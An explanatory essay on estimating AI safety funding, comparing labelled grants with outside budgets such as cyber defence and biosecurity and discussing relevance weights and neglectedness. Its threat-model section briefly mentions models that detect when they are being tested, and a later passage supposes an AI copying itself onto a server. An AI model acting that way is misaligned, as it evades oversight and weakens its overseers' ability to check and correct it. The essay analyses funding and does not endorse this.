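# Safety-relevant AI spending that falls outside the "AI safety" label

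## What estimates of AI safety spending count and what they leave out

AI safety spending is the money that donors, governments and companies put into keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. No statistical office collects figures on it. The few existing estimates come mostly from people who work in or near the field and add up what they find in grant databases and announcements. Donors use the totals to judge whether the field is short of money and where the shortage is worst, so what the totals include matters.

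Estimates of AI safety spending mostly include or exclude money according to how it is labelled. They count a grant to an institute that describes its work as AI safety, but not a government's budget for protecting hospital computers from hackers, even if the hackers have started to use AI. Labelled spending is money given or spent under the name of AI safety, alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) or AI risk reduction. Outside spending is money that is spent for another stated purpose but may also reduce a threat from AI.

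Comparing the two only makes sense one threat at a time. A threat model is a specific account of how AI could cause serious harm, and five of them matter for spending. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people who run them, and those people can no longer correct or stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes two early warnings of it. Some models can tell when someone is testing them, and developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which makes the supervision hard for human operators to verify. The second is misuse in cyber attacks, in which criminals or states use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The third is misuse in biology, in which AI helps someone make a biological weapon they could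 not have made alone, at worst one that starts a pandemic.

The other two are less technical. Concentration of power is the threat that a company, faction or government gains such a large lead through AI that courts, voters and rivals can no longer check it. Manipulation and fraud involve using AI to deceive people on a large scale, from phone calls with cloned voices to mass political persuasion.

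### The main counts

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the site of the research group AI Impacts, is an early count that later estimates still cite. It adds up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe) from machine superintelligence. It includes projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field identified as such. For organisations that worked on AI safety only part of the time, it estimates the share from their mix of projects.

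The post's author acknowledges that the estimate leaves out mainstream computer scientists' work on verification (checking that a system meets its specification), control, auditing and transparency if they do it for reasons other than AI safety. It also leaves out near-term AI policy. The author excluded verification and control because their relevance is much harder to assess and their budgets are harder to find, but did not argue that this work was worthless against the threat. The author describes the data as fairly representing "the community of people who explicitly think they are working on AI safety", but people have since used the data to measure protection against the threat.

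Later summaries cite this source for a total of about $9 million in 2017, but the version on the AI Impacts site gives $10.5 million, a forecast the author calls a very loose guess. The 2016 figure of $6.56 million is firmer. The author also tried to count money in the year the work took place rather than the year the funding was announced, an advantage over some newer counts. For one large round of grants, that meant counting nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

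An overview of AI safety funding, begun in 2023 and updated in January 2025 with data for 2024, counts research on risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks. It leaves out what it treats as near-term concerns, namely effects on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. Excluding disinformation omits a good part of the work on manipulation. The 2024 total was $111.2 million, of which $63.6 million came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. For funders that support several causes, the overview includes only their AI funding, such as $13.2 million of the $19.9 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave that year.

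The total depends on the rule for what to count. A reader of the overview compiled another table for the same year, which came to $189 million. The reader projected Open Philanthropy's grants forward instead of counting them, allowed $30 million for safety work at AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce, and assumed that one institute would spend $30 million, where the later tally has $5 million. Estimates for academic research vary even more. The overview's author put its contribution at about $1 million a year, within a range from $220,000, if one counts only academics with ties to the effective altruism movement, to $64 million, if one counts the others too. The top of that range is almost 300 times the bottom.

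The newest figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers and donors. It covers grantmaking focused on AI safety, and its compiler warns that many numbers are best guesses from public information and that some money is counted twice, as when one funder gives to another. The table's eleven rows are all philanthropic and include no government bodies or AI companies. They total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026.

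| Year | Total | What the figure is | Whose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75M | estimated spending | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.28M | estimated spending | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.56M | estimated spending | AI Impacts |
| 2017 | $10.5M | forecast | AI Impacts |
| 2024 | $111M | grants, with some estimates | the overview begun in 2023 |
| 2025 | about $550M | grants, with some estimates | sum of the bulletin's rows |
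| 2026 | about $1.8B | what funders expect to give | sum of the bulletin's rows |

The last column of that table matters, and the totals are not one series. Between 2024 and 2025 the total rises almost fivefold, and Coefficient Giving accounts for about three quarters of the rise, going from $63.6 million to $400 million. Some of the rise is surely growth. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, more than doubled the money it directed in the same period. But the bulletin's $400 million includes every public grant from two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, while the overview covered research on advanced AI. Nobody has recounted one year by the other year's rule, so it is unclear how much of the rise is actual growth.

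### Total giving, pledges and grants paid

Coefficient Giving is also the easiest funder to misquote, because $1 billion is both its approximate total giving for 2025 and its expected AI safety giving for 2026. The 2025 total covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. The $400 million is the public AI part of that total, and the bulletin's compiler did not know how much non-public AI money to add. The 2026 figure is the bulletin's forecast for AI safety alone. AI safety received a smaller share in earlier years, about 12% of the roughly $2.8 billion that the foundation had given since 2017, by the overview's estimate.

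The bulletin is not always consistent with its own rule. Its 2025 entry for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $35 million and 89 grants, covers the whole round, including biosecurity and other causes.

Some of the bulletin's figures for 2026 are estimates of expected money, which are less certain than recorded grants and sometimes based on little evidence. Longview's website listed its all-time total as $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June, and the compiler doubled the difference to get about $350 million for the year. Commitments reported by recipients are also hard to assign to a year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports what funders committed to the nonprofit research organisation during 2025, but the money is for growing from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year, so much of it will be spent in 2026 or later. The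 funders include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which all have their own rows in the bulletin, so adding recipients' announcements to funders' totals would count these dollars twice.

### Safety work inside AI companies

AI companies employ many safety researchers but mostly do not publish what the work costs, so estimators have had to guess from headcounts. The 2017 count assumed a cost of $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing, and counted three or four full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind at the end of 2016. The overview begun in 2023 multiplied the size of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture by an average wage, then doubled the result to cover expenses other than wages. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their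 wages. The resulting estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The author thought it too low because the companies probably spend far more on computing than nonprofits do. These companies have grown so much since then that the estimate is of little use for 2026, and the bulletin has no replacement for it.

Companies' safety grants are easier to see than their internal spending. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the AI Safety Fund, which four large developers and several philanthropies set up in 2023, at over $10 million. Company contributions to it are a small part of what companies spend on safety.

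Company figures, like other spending figures, are also an imprecise measure of how much work gets done. AI Impacts notes that a researcher who moves from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI may cost ten times as much without doing ten times the work. Labelled spending is an attempt to measure direct effort, meaning the resources of people deliberately working on a problem. It measures this unevenly and leaves out indirect effort, meaning the resources of people working on something else whose results help with the problem.

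### How the labelled money divides among the threats

None of these counts splits its total by threat model. The 2017 post sorted money by type of work, such as technical research, strategy and outreach, and its inclusion rule limited the count to one threat, superintelligence that escapes human control. The bulletin describes funders' priorities in words. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that gave $30 million in 2025, works within AI safety on cooperation between advanced AI systems, misuse prevention and AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people should protect). AI welfare falls under none of the five threats, but the total includes money for it.

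The closest thing to a split by cause is a breakdown of the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. The fund allocated about $34 million that year. An analyst assigned each of the 89 recipients to one or two causes based on its website. The estimate for each cause is the midpoint between a strict total, which counts only organisations that clearly worked on it, and a generous total, which adds every organisation that had it as one of two causes. AI received an estimated $29.4 million (86%) and biosecurity $2.6 million (7%). Most of the rest went to a mix of causes ranging from forecasting to fertility.

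The AI share is robust, since even the strict total gives 82%. But the breakdown treats AI as a single category, so it does not show how much went to loss of control and how much to other risks, such as concentration of power. The biosecurity category does not separate AI-enabled weapons from other dangers either. Tallinn's stated priorities lean towards restricting AI itself, through speed limits, off-switches and certification of data centres. That suggests much of the money was aimed at loss of control, though this is inferred from the funder's priorities rather than counted.

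The common claim that a particular threat gets almost no money therefore has less evidence behind it than it seems to. No published total exists for spending labelled as work on concentration of power or on fraud. Someone who says that either is underfunded by label is probably right, but is inferring this from the absence of organisations named for the problem.

### Where the label gives out

Government institutes are hard to classify. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute and was later renamed the AI Security Institute by ministers. Its work includes research on keeping AI systems under human control, which fits the scope of all the counts above, but a strict reading of the label would exclude it because of the name change. The institute's Alignment Project clearly counts as AI safety. The Department for Science,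 Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts the project's funding at over £27 million, for some 60 research projects. That sum combines public money with £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft and others. It covers only this fund, not the institute's own budget, and the bulletin's table includes neither.

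The label "AI resilience", by contrast, has grown to cover things that used to have their own names. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, pledged $25 billion to two programmes, one for curing diseases and one for AI resilience. The pledge had no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and the foundation has not published how it will divide the sum. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, promised at least $1 billion over the following year across life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programmes.

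The resilience programme is broad. In March 2026 Taylor listed children's use of AI, the safety of AI models, and biosecurity, including natural outbreaks. By June the list also included cyber defence. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the programme, explains that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, but that he and his colleagues now see this as one part of what is needed. He wants better indoor air cleaning, protective equipment, and cyber protection for organisations that cannot afford it. Much of his biosecurity paragraph is about general public health.

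Some of this spending is already included in AI safety totals. Zaremba reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The bulletin, which set out to count labelled AI safety spending, uses a figure of $130 million and the $1 billion plan to estimate that the foundation will provide $250 million of AI safety money in 2026. If the split among Zaremba's four areas is roughly even, most of that $250 million is for biosecurity, cyber defence and young people, which such counts normally exclude.

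The foundation's past giving was small compared with its pledges. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts its 2024 grants at about $7.6 million, including $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley. The overview lists $9.9 million in 2024 for OpenAI's alignment grants alone, more than the nonprofit paid out in total. Either the company paid the remainder directly or the entry records awards rather than payments. In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations, according to a tax filing reported by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that must be the $40.5 million it gave to community nonprofits, which explains why the bulletin lists zero for its AI safety giving that year.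 Giving has since accelerated. In December 2026, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported $1 billion in commitments across all causes over eight months, with hundreds of millions already paid.

Researchers, like donors, have changed what counts as AI safety. The Singapore Consensus covers technical research and excludes AI policy research. Its 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth pillar, beside risk assessment, safe development and control, on the ground that incidents have shown prevention alone is not enough. Under that heading, Casper and Mindermann list screening of commercial DNA orders, tools for patching software faster and monitoring to identify users who may be vulnerable. Elsewhere they call for filters that keep child abuse images out of training data. Verification, which the 2017 count left to mainstream computer science, is a core part of the agenda.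 Under this scope, much of what biosecurity offices, security firms and content moderators already do would count as AI safety, or at least as the use of its results. None of the agenda's seven policy areas is about concentration of power.

### The money outside the label

Four kinds of spending outside the "AI safety" label are closest to the five threats. Governments and firms spend on cyber defence to protect networks and software from intruders. Biosecurity spending goes to preventing, detecting and responding to dangerous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Public agencies enforce competition law by policing mergers and monopolies, which bears on who ends up with power over AI. Online platforms employ trust-and-safety teams to find and remove scams, fake accounts and abuse. Loss of control has no obvious equivalent, though some cyber defence may help there too.

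Government spending that is relevant to AI safety but not labeled as such is spread across many agencies, so totaling it usually requires a budget crosscut, which adds up what all of a government's agencies spend on one purpose. Deciding how much of that total to count is harder. Donors use these totals to judge neglectedness, or how few resources a problem receives. Alongside the problem's scale and solvability, they treat neglectedness as a sign of marginal value, which is the good the next dollar would do rather than the average good of all the dollars so far. Outside spending makes a problem less neglected only to the extent that it does the same job as direct effort. The relevance weight is the fraction of each outside dollar that counts as direct effort against a given AI threat.

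The resources that a threat receives are L + wB, where L is labelled money, B is the outside budget and w is the relevance weight. A hypothetical threat might have $20 million of labelled money and an outside budget of $20 billion. With a weight of zero, it receives $20 million and looks badly neglected. A weight of one in a thousand doubles that to $40 million. With a weight of one in twenty, it receives over $1 billion, and a donor who had put it at the top of their list might reasonably remove it. The weight can also be negative, if the outside work makes the threat worse.

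Nobody has measured w, the fraction of a budget that addresses the threat from AI, for any of the four kinds of spending. Small differences in w change the total by more than the counts of labelled money disagree. Whether a threat that looks underfunded by its label is still underfunded once the other budgets are counted therefore depends on w, and on whether a single fraction is the right measure for a whole budget.

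## The case for counting only dedicated effort

Nobody has measured the relevance weight for outside budgets, so one option is to exclude those budgets from the count. People who take this view can accept that cyber defence or biosecurity offices do something about AI threats. They argue that a donor can reach the right decision without quantifying that work, as long as the donor allows for it at a later step.

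The fullest statement of the method is *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which careers do the most good. 80,000 Hours developed the framework from one created by Coefficient Giving. It uses ageing to illustrate the difference between direct and indirect effort. Very few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, but biomedical research as a whole is far larger and answers many related questions. 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress on ageing has probably come from this indirect work. It still usually scores only direct effort, because indirect effort is hard to measure and even harder to adjust for usefulness. An earlier version of the framework included accidental contributions, but its designers dropped them as impractical.

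### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

A donor wants to know how much good an extra dollar does. The framework splits that into three factors:

- Scale is the good done per fraction of the problem solved.
- Solvability is the fraction solved per proportional increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources that one more dollar brings about.

When the donor multiplies the three, the intermediate units cancel and good done per dollar remains. In symbols, the value of an extra dollar is

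S × e / R

where S is the value of solving the whole problem, e the fraction of it solved per proportional increase in resources, and R the resources it already receives.

Spending varies enormously between problems, which is why small spending totals matter so much in arguments about AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to work against factory farming. To keep such numbers manageable, it scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a tenfold difference. A problem with $100 million of direct spending gets 6 for neglectedness, and one with $1 billion gets 4. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another if its summed score is at least four points higher, and it treats a difference of three or less as closer to a tie.

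### Why the counting rule need not matter

The formula leaves open whose resources R should include. Suppose that progress on a threat depends on direct effort D and on weighted indirect effort W, which is the outside budget multiplied by its relevance weight:

P = k·ln(D + W)

P is the fraction of the problem solved, and k is a constant that is larger for easier problems. The logarithm means that each doubling of total effort produces the same amount of progress. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that fields made up of many dissimilar one-off problems, such as research or lobbying, should follow this pattern, and supports this with data that include drug approvals and historical research progress. Cotton-Barratt had already argued for the same relationship for a single problem of unknown difficulty.

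An extra dollar of direct spending raises P by k/(D + W), the derivative of P with respect to D. A donor who calculates e/R gets this same result with either count. If R is D + W, then e equals k, so e/R is k/(D + W). If R is D alone, e is smaller, because a 1% rise in direct effort is a much smaller rise in total effort. In that case e is k·D/(D + W), and dividing it by D also gives k/(D + W).

Take a threat with $200 million of direct effort and $1.8 billion of weighted indirect effort, and let k be 0.1.

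| What the donor counts | R | e | Share of the problem that an extra $10 million solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weighted effort | $2 billion | 0.10 | 0.05% |
| Direct effort, with e measured against direct effort | $200 million | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| Direct effort, with e left at k | $200 million | 0.10 | 0.5% |

The donor in the last row divides by D but uses the solvability that goes with D + W, and so overstates the value of the money tenfold. In general, this mistake overstates the value by a factor of (D + W)/D.

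The top two rows agree whether or not returns are logarithmic, since e is read from the same curve in both cases. But the shape of the curve affects how large an error a donor makes by ignoring the outside work. According to the forum post *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Coefficient Giving treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a flatter curve, on which the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to R^0.375. On that curve, a donor who believed that a $2 billion field had only $200 million would overstate the value of the next dollar by a factor of about 2.4.

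80,000 Hours claims only that a consistently weighted count should give "roughly the same answer" as its own. The two answers differ slightly because 80,000 Hours uses doublings instead of marginal changes. In the example, doubling direct effort solves about 0.95% of the problem, and doubling all effort solves about 6.9%. Dividing each figure by its own R makes the result for the direct count about 38% higher, a difference of 0.3 points on the framework's scale, which is too small to matter.

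Defenders of counting only dedicated effort can say that a direct count loses almost nothing if the donor uses it to ask what a given increase in dedicated work would achieve. The donor also doesn't have to estimate the relevance weight, which mostly determines a weighted count. Someone with $10 million to spend on loss of control has to look at the available projects anyway, and may well notice if other people have already tried the promising approaches. 80,000 Hours gives this earlier work as its reason for expecting extra direct effort to make slower progress on problems where most of the work is indirect.

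### Whether donors make the correction

Accounting for this spending under solvability doesn't remove the difficulty, though. 80,000 Hours describes solvability as typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires a forecast. A donor who cannot estimate how much cyber defence helps against AI-enabled attacks will also struggle to estimate how much that defence reduces what a new grant achieves.

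In practice people often quote the small total and skip the correction. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Gavin Leech, 2020) opens with a series of such figures. They include an 80,000 Hours estimate from 2019 of less than $50 million a year for AI safety and the worst biological risks together, and a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that any one of hundreds of company buildings along a highway has more resources than all work on AI safety. Another is Seb Farquhar's total of $9.09 million, which omits the same verification and auditing work as the AI Impacts count. Leech, then a PhD student, wrote that numbers like these helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on. Farquhar discloses the omission in a footnote, but a reader who remembers only the total still has the wrong e. Nobody seems to have surveyed how often donors correct for this, so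 the claim that they rarely do rests on examples.

A popular shortcut, ranking problems by scale and neglectedness alone, makes the mistake more likely. It draws support from the forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, which argues that the tractability (solvability) of the problems people bother to analyse varies in practice by only two or three orders of magnitude, while neglectedness on the 80,000 Hours scale spans six. The argument assumes logarithmic returns to all the resources a problem receives, and two threats with the same k can have very different values of k·D/(D + W). A donor who assumes tractability is about the same everywhere and uses a labelled total ends up in the bottom row of the table.

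As a safeguard, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise, since some group is usually working on it. This minimum is sensible for obscure problems but makes little difference for fraud or concentration of power, where the outside budgets may run to billions.

### Whether a threat needs people who aim at it

The equation above puts D and W inside the same logarithm, which makes a weighted outside dollar a perfect substitute for a direct one. Some people in the field think this is wrong for the central problem, or that the weight is so low that W hardly matters.

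Leech had estimated that the contribution to AI safety from academics in neighbouring fields is of at least the same order of magnitude as that from dedicated researchers, even if a unit of the academics' work is 80% less effective. Buck Shlegeris, of the alignment nonprofit Redwood Research, disagreed in a comment on Leech's post. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He argued that alignment probably needs "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of its core problems. He estimated that dedicated researchers do about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implies a much steeper discount on the academics' work than 80%.

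If dedicated researchers do supply 70% of the effective effort, W is three sevenths of D, and a donor who ignores W overstates the value of an extra dollar by about 43%, which is a third of a point on the 80,000 Hours scale. If Shlegeris is right, the labelled total is a good enough guide for loss of control, and the tenfold example applies to some other threat.

The 70% figure is one person's judgement, made in 2020 by someone who works in dedicated AI safety. He did point to some evidence. Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions over about two decades, and also named two from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he had happened to come across, and agreed that value would be a better measure than his headcounts. He asked whether anyone knew of a review that ranked contributions to alignment.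 Without one, there is little evidence for either his 80% or the 70%.

A commenter who signed as Vojta, probably the Vojta Kovařík whom Leech thanks for feedback, was more openly unsure. He wondered how much less useful research on a relevant topic is when the researcher doesn't know that AI might be an existential risk. He could imagine a loss of 10%, and would not have been too surprised by 98%, so $100 million of such research might count as $90 million or as $2 million. He argued that if motive matters that much, getting academics to do the same research for the right reasons would bring huge gains, so he did not conclude that donors should ignore academia. But a donor who wants to recruit outsiders needs to know how many there are and what they work on, which is a problem for people who count only dedicated effort.

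The view is stronger when a problem has parts that do not substitute for each other. The discussion under Leech's post gives the example of alignment and robustness (a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy or unfamiliar). A safe system probably needs both, so extra robustness work cannot make up for a shortage of alignment work. Suppose that in the earlier example half of k belongs to a part of the problem that only dedicated people work on, and that they spend all of their $200 million on it. An extra $10 million there solves 0.25% of the whole problem, which is five times the corrected figure in the table and half the uncorrected one. A single total for the threat, weighted or not, would not show this.

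Indirect help may also fade as the neighbouring field grows. As a field branches into more specialities, a shrinking share of its results is useful for problems outside its main interests. Even if general progress in machine learning helped alignment a lot in the past, it could help little per dollar from now on, and the future rate is what matters to a donor.

The case for counting only dedicated effort applies mostly to loss of control, where few people outside the field were trying to solve the problem. It is weaker for fraud, because a bank's fraud team is trying to stop fraud whether or not the caller has used AI to clone someone's voice.

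Even for loss of control, the "AI safety" label is a worse guide to people's aims than it used to be. David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". In those years, people who deliberately worked on alignment had probably adopted the label too. Safety research has since become more mainstream, so counting only organisations that call their work AI safety probably misses a growing amount of direct effort, which even a strict version of this view should include.

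### Spillovers in every field

Ben Todd, of 80,000 Hours, accepted Leech's central point but doubted that it changed much. Most of the problems his organisation recommends also benefit from work done for other reasons. Universities employ many people who study animals, and some of their research bears on animal sentience and farm conditions, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare is well resourced. If indirect effort were nine times direct effort for every problem, an extra dollar would be worth a tenth of what the direct count suggests for each one, and the ranking would stay the same. On this argument, Leech's estimate should lower AI safety's rank only if AI safety gets proportionally more outside help than other problems do.

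Todd added that the effect should be larger for problems that look very small. He thought it probably made AI safety look less neglected compared with climate change, but perhaps not compared with global priorities research, a tiny field that studies which problems matter most.

The spillovers are probably uneven across the five AI threats, because little outside spending resembles work on loss of control. Suppose two threats are equal in scale and difficulty, but the first has $100 million of direct effort and $50 million of weighted indirect effort, while the second has $10 million of direct effort and $1 billion of weighted indirect effort. If we count only direct effort, the next dollar looks ten times as valuable for the second threat. If we count both kinds, it is worth almost seven times as much for the first.

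Outside attention seems uneven even within technical AI work. The forum post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scores each area on how much it helps and how neglected it is, though its author calls the scores "entirely subjective". Robustness to unfamiliar inputs gets 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, and its neglect score falls from 5 in 2015 to 3 in 2020 and a projected 1 in 2030. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealised agents reason and choose, gets 3 for helpfulness, and its neglect score falls only from 9 to 8 to 7 over the same years. If the scores are about right, outside researchers went mainly to the less helpful of the two areas.

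Leech accepted Todd's point about rankings but thought the absolute level of indirect resources still mattered. Someone planning a career or a research programme in AI safety needs to know whether thousands of capable people are about to arrive from neighbouring fields, even if every other cause can expect the same. Todd thought it worth estimating the indirect resources for each problem to check whether they are similar.

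## The case for counting relevant work whatever its label

Some people want to follow Todd's suggestion in full and estimate the indirect resources for each problem. They argue that a grant's label does not change how much the work it funds reduces a threat. If a tool for detecting tampered software stops an AI system from copying itself onto a server, it does not matter whether its developers were worried about AI or about credit card thieves.

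Some of the academic contributions that Leech lists in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* support counting relevant work whatever its label. One is inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone wants from how they act. Leech calls it a limited but fruitful model for thinking about how AI could learn human values. Labels and aims can also differ within the field. When Leech looked at Stanford's Center for AI Safety in 2020, it worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment or human-level AI. Counting by name would include the centre and counting by concern about superintelligence would exclude it, while counting by content would require reading the research.

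Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a definition on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. They find it simple and appealing, but argue that it is in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. This definition ignores a project's label but still depends on its aim. Counting by relevance ignores both, so a budget can qualify even if nobody responsible for it has thought about AI.

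### What goes into the weight

Effective spending on a threat extends the sum L + wB to several outside budgets, each with its own relevance weight against that threat:

E = L + w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …

Labelled money has a weight of one by convention. But if a grant's label doesn't matter, labelled grants need checking too, and some, such as those for AI welfare, address none of the five threats. The convention also means that w compares an outside dollar with the average labelled dollar, so if labelled work turned out to achieve little, every outside budget would need a higher weight even though the outside work hadn't improved.

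The weight itself is easier to argue about in three parts:

w = s × c × d

Here s is the share of the budget spent on work relevant to the threat. A ministry's machine learning programme may spend most of its money on weather forecasting and medical images, and only a small part on studying why systems fail. Finding s is mostly accounting, which is tedious but possible where budget lines are public.

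The second part, c, is how well the relevant work carries over to the AI-driven version of the threat. Work on the right topic can carry over badly. A commenter on Leech's post who was putting AI systems into hospital radiology clinics estimated that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how the models work inside. Most of it aimed to increase users' trust. A count by topic would include all of that research, although on this estimate less than a tenth of it helps.

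The third part, d, is the direction of the effect. It is 1 if all the relevant work helps and −1 if all of it makes the threat worse. For a mixture, d is the helpful share minus the harmful share, so if three quarters of the work helps and one quarter does equal harm, d is 0.5. The direction is unsettled for AI research. Another commenter thought almost all dedicated safety research advances safety more than the power of AI systems, whereas most academic AI research is neutral or does the opposite.

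Commercial work can advance alignment and also speed up progress towards stronger AI systems. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Leech quotes, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot told only to minimise dust. It might throw out dusty valuables or rip open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody could sell such a robot, so companies have a strong reason to learn how to give robots the right goals. Garfinkel saw this as good news, because the product has to wait until someone has done some alignment work. Leech worried that the alignment of weak systems may itself be weak, and that the work could also speed up progress towards stronger ones.

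### How the errors multiply

Suppose $50 million of labelled money goes to a threat, and there is one outside budget of $10 billion. The central guess is that 10% of the outside budget bears on the threat, the work carries over at 30%, and the direction factor is 0.5.

| Guess | Share (s) | Carry-over (c) | Direction (d) | Weight | Outside money counted | Effective spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
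| Every factor halved | 5% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.19% | $19M | $69M |
| Central | 10% | 30% | 0.5 | 1.5% | $150M | $200M |
| Every factor doubled | 20% | 60% | 1 | 12% | $1.2B | $1.25B |
| Central, but slightly harmful | 10% | 30% | −0.1 | −0.3% | −$30M | $20M |

In the first and third rows, every factor is between half and twice its central guess. The two weights still differ 64-fold, and effective spending differs 18-fold. If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar also differs 18-fold.

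That is close to the worst case, since errors in three separate guesses should partly cancel. If each guess is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the typical error in the weight is 2 to the power of √3, or about 3.3, rather than 8. The outside money would then usually fall between about $45 million and $500 million. But the errors are probably not independent when one person makes all three guesses, because someone who thinks well of a field will probably rate it highly on each.

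The last row shows a different kind of error. If d could be positive or negative, no multiple of the central guess covers the possibilities, and the outside budget may reduce effective spending.

People who favour weighting can answer that leaving the budget out is also a guess, because it sets w to zero. That gives a total of $50 million, which is lower than the total with every factor halved. The weighted count at least shows which assumption the total depends on, so a critic who thinks the carry-over is 3% rather than 30% can change that figure and recalculate.

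### Leech's estimate of academic work

Leech's post is probably still the fullest attempt at such a count for AI safety. He counted people instead of money. He began with a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and then estimated the fraction of their work that was relevant:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the percentage of AI work that goes into capabilities (what the systems can do), and S is the percentage that goes into short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety that overlaps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. The first term covers useful by-products of capabilities work, and the second covers safety work on present systems that also helps later. Leech multiplied the relevant headcount by 0.2, his 80% discount for people who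 are not trying to solve the long-term problem.

With made-up inputs of 90% for C, 2% for S, 2% for CS and 20% for SL, SR is 0.76%. That leaves about 640 of the 84,000 academics, which the discount reduces to the equivalent of about 130 dedicated researchers. Leech cites a 2019 review that covered about 110 AI safety researchers who published that year. So even if more than 99% of academic AI research is irrelevant and the rest is heavily discounted, academics can match the dedicated field because there are so many of them.

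The result is fragile because it is proportional to SL, which appears in both terms. With SL at 2% instead of 20%, the academics are equivalent to 13 dedicated researchers. Leech acknowledges that the relevance of this work would be near zero if short-term and long-term safety are really separate problems.

Leech was highly confident that the academic contribution is notable but had little confidence in the particular numbers. His estimate is cautious in several ways. He counted only technical AI research at universities, leaving out industry, other disciplines and the institutes best known for safety work. He also ignored advantages of academia such as experienced supervisors, influence on policy and access to government money.

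The model accounts less carefully for the direction of the effect. It has a term for the share and a discount for the carry-over, but nothing for harm, so d is always 1. Leech wrote that he hadn't thought much about potential harms, and suggested that researchers with short-term concerns might crowd out the others. He added in a separate list of caveats that an extra academic would probably do more for capabilities than for alignment. That could make the weight small, or even negative, for someone who thinks faster progress in AI increases the risk.

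Leech did not think his result changed the priority of AI safety, because even the larger field was tiny next to the investment in making AI more capable. In a later review of the post, he wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He thought the model could be very useful if someone replaced the headcount with any measure of productivity on the real problem. That verdict is fair, but the argument shows only that the weight of academic AI research is probably above zero. A donor needs to know whether it is closer to one in a thousand or one in twenty.

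Both sides of the comparison have since changed, and labelled giving is now many times larger. Leech had expected academic safety work to grow and possibly outstrip the dedicated field. A later forum post, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, describes faculty who were at least starting to learn about existential risk with an open mind, and its author expected academic-style safety research to become less neglected. In his review, Leech also predicted that industry would play a bigger part in safety. His model had left industry out and put commercial research at about a tenth of academic research by number of papers.

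The 2020 ratio therefore can't be applied to 2026. The academics who have adopted the label since then were presumably those whose work was already closest to AI safety. If so, the work still outside the label is less relevant on average than unlabeled work was in 2020, and a weight that was right then would now be too high.

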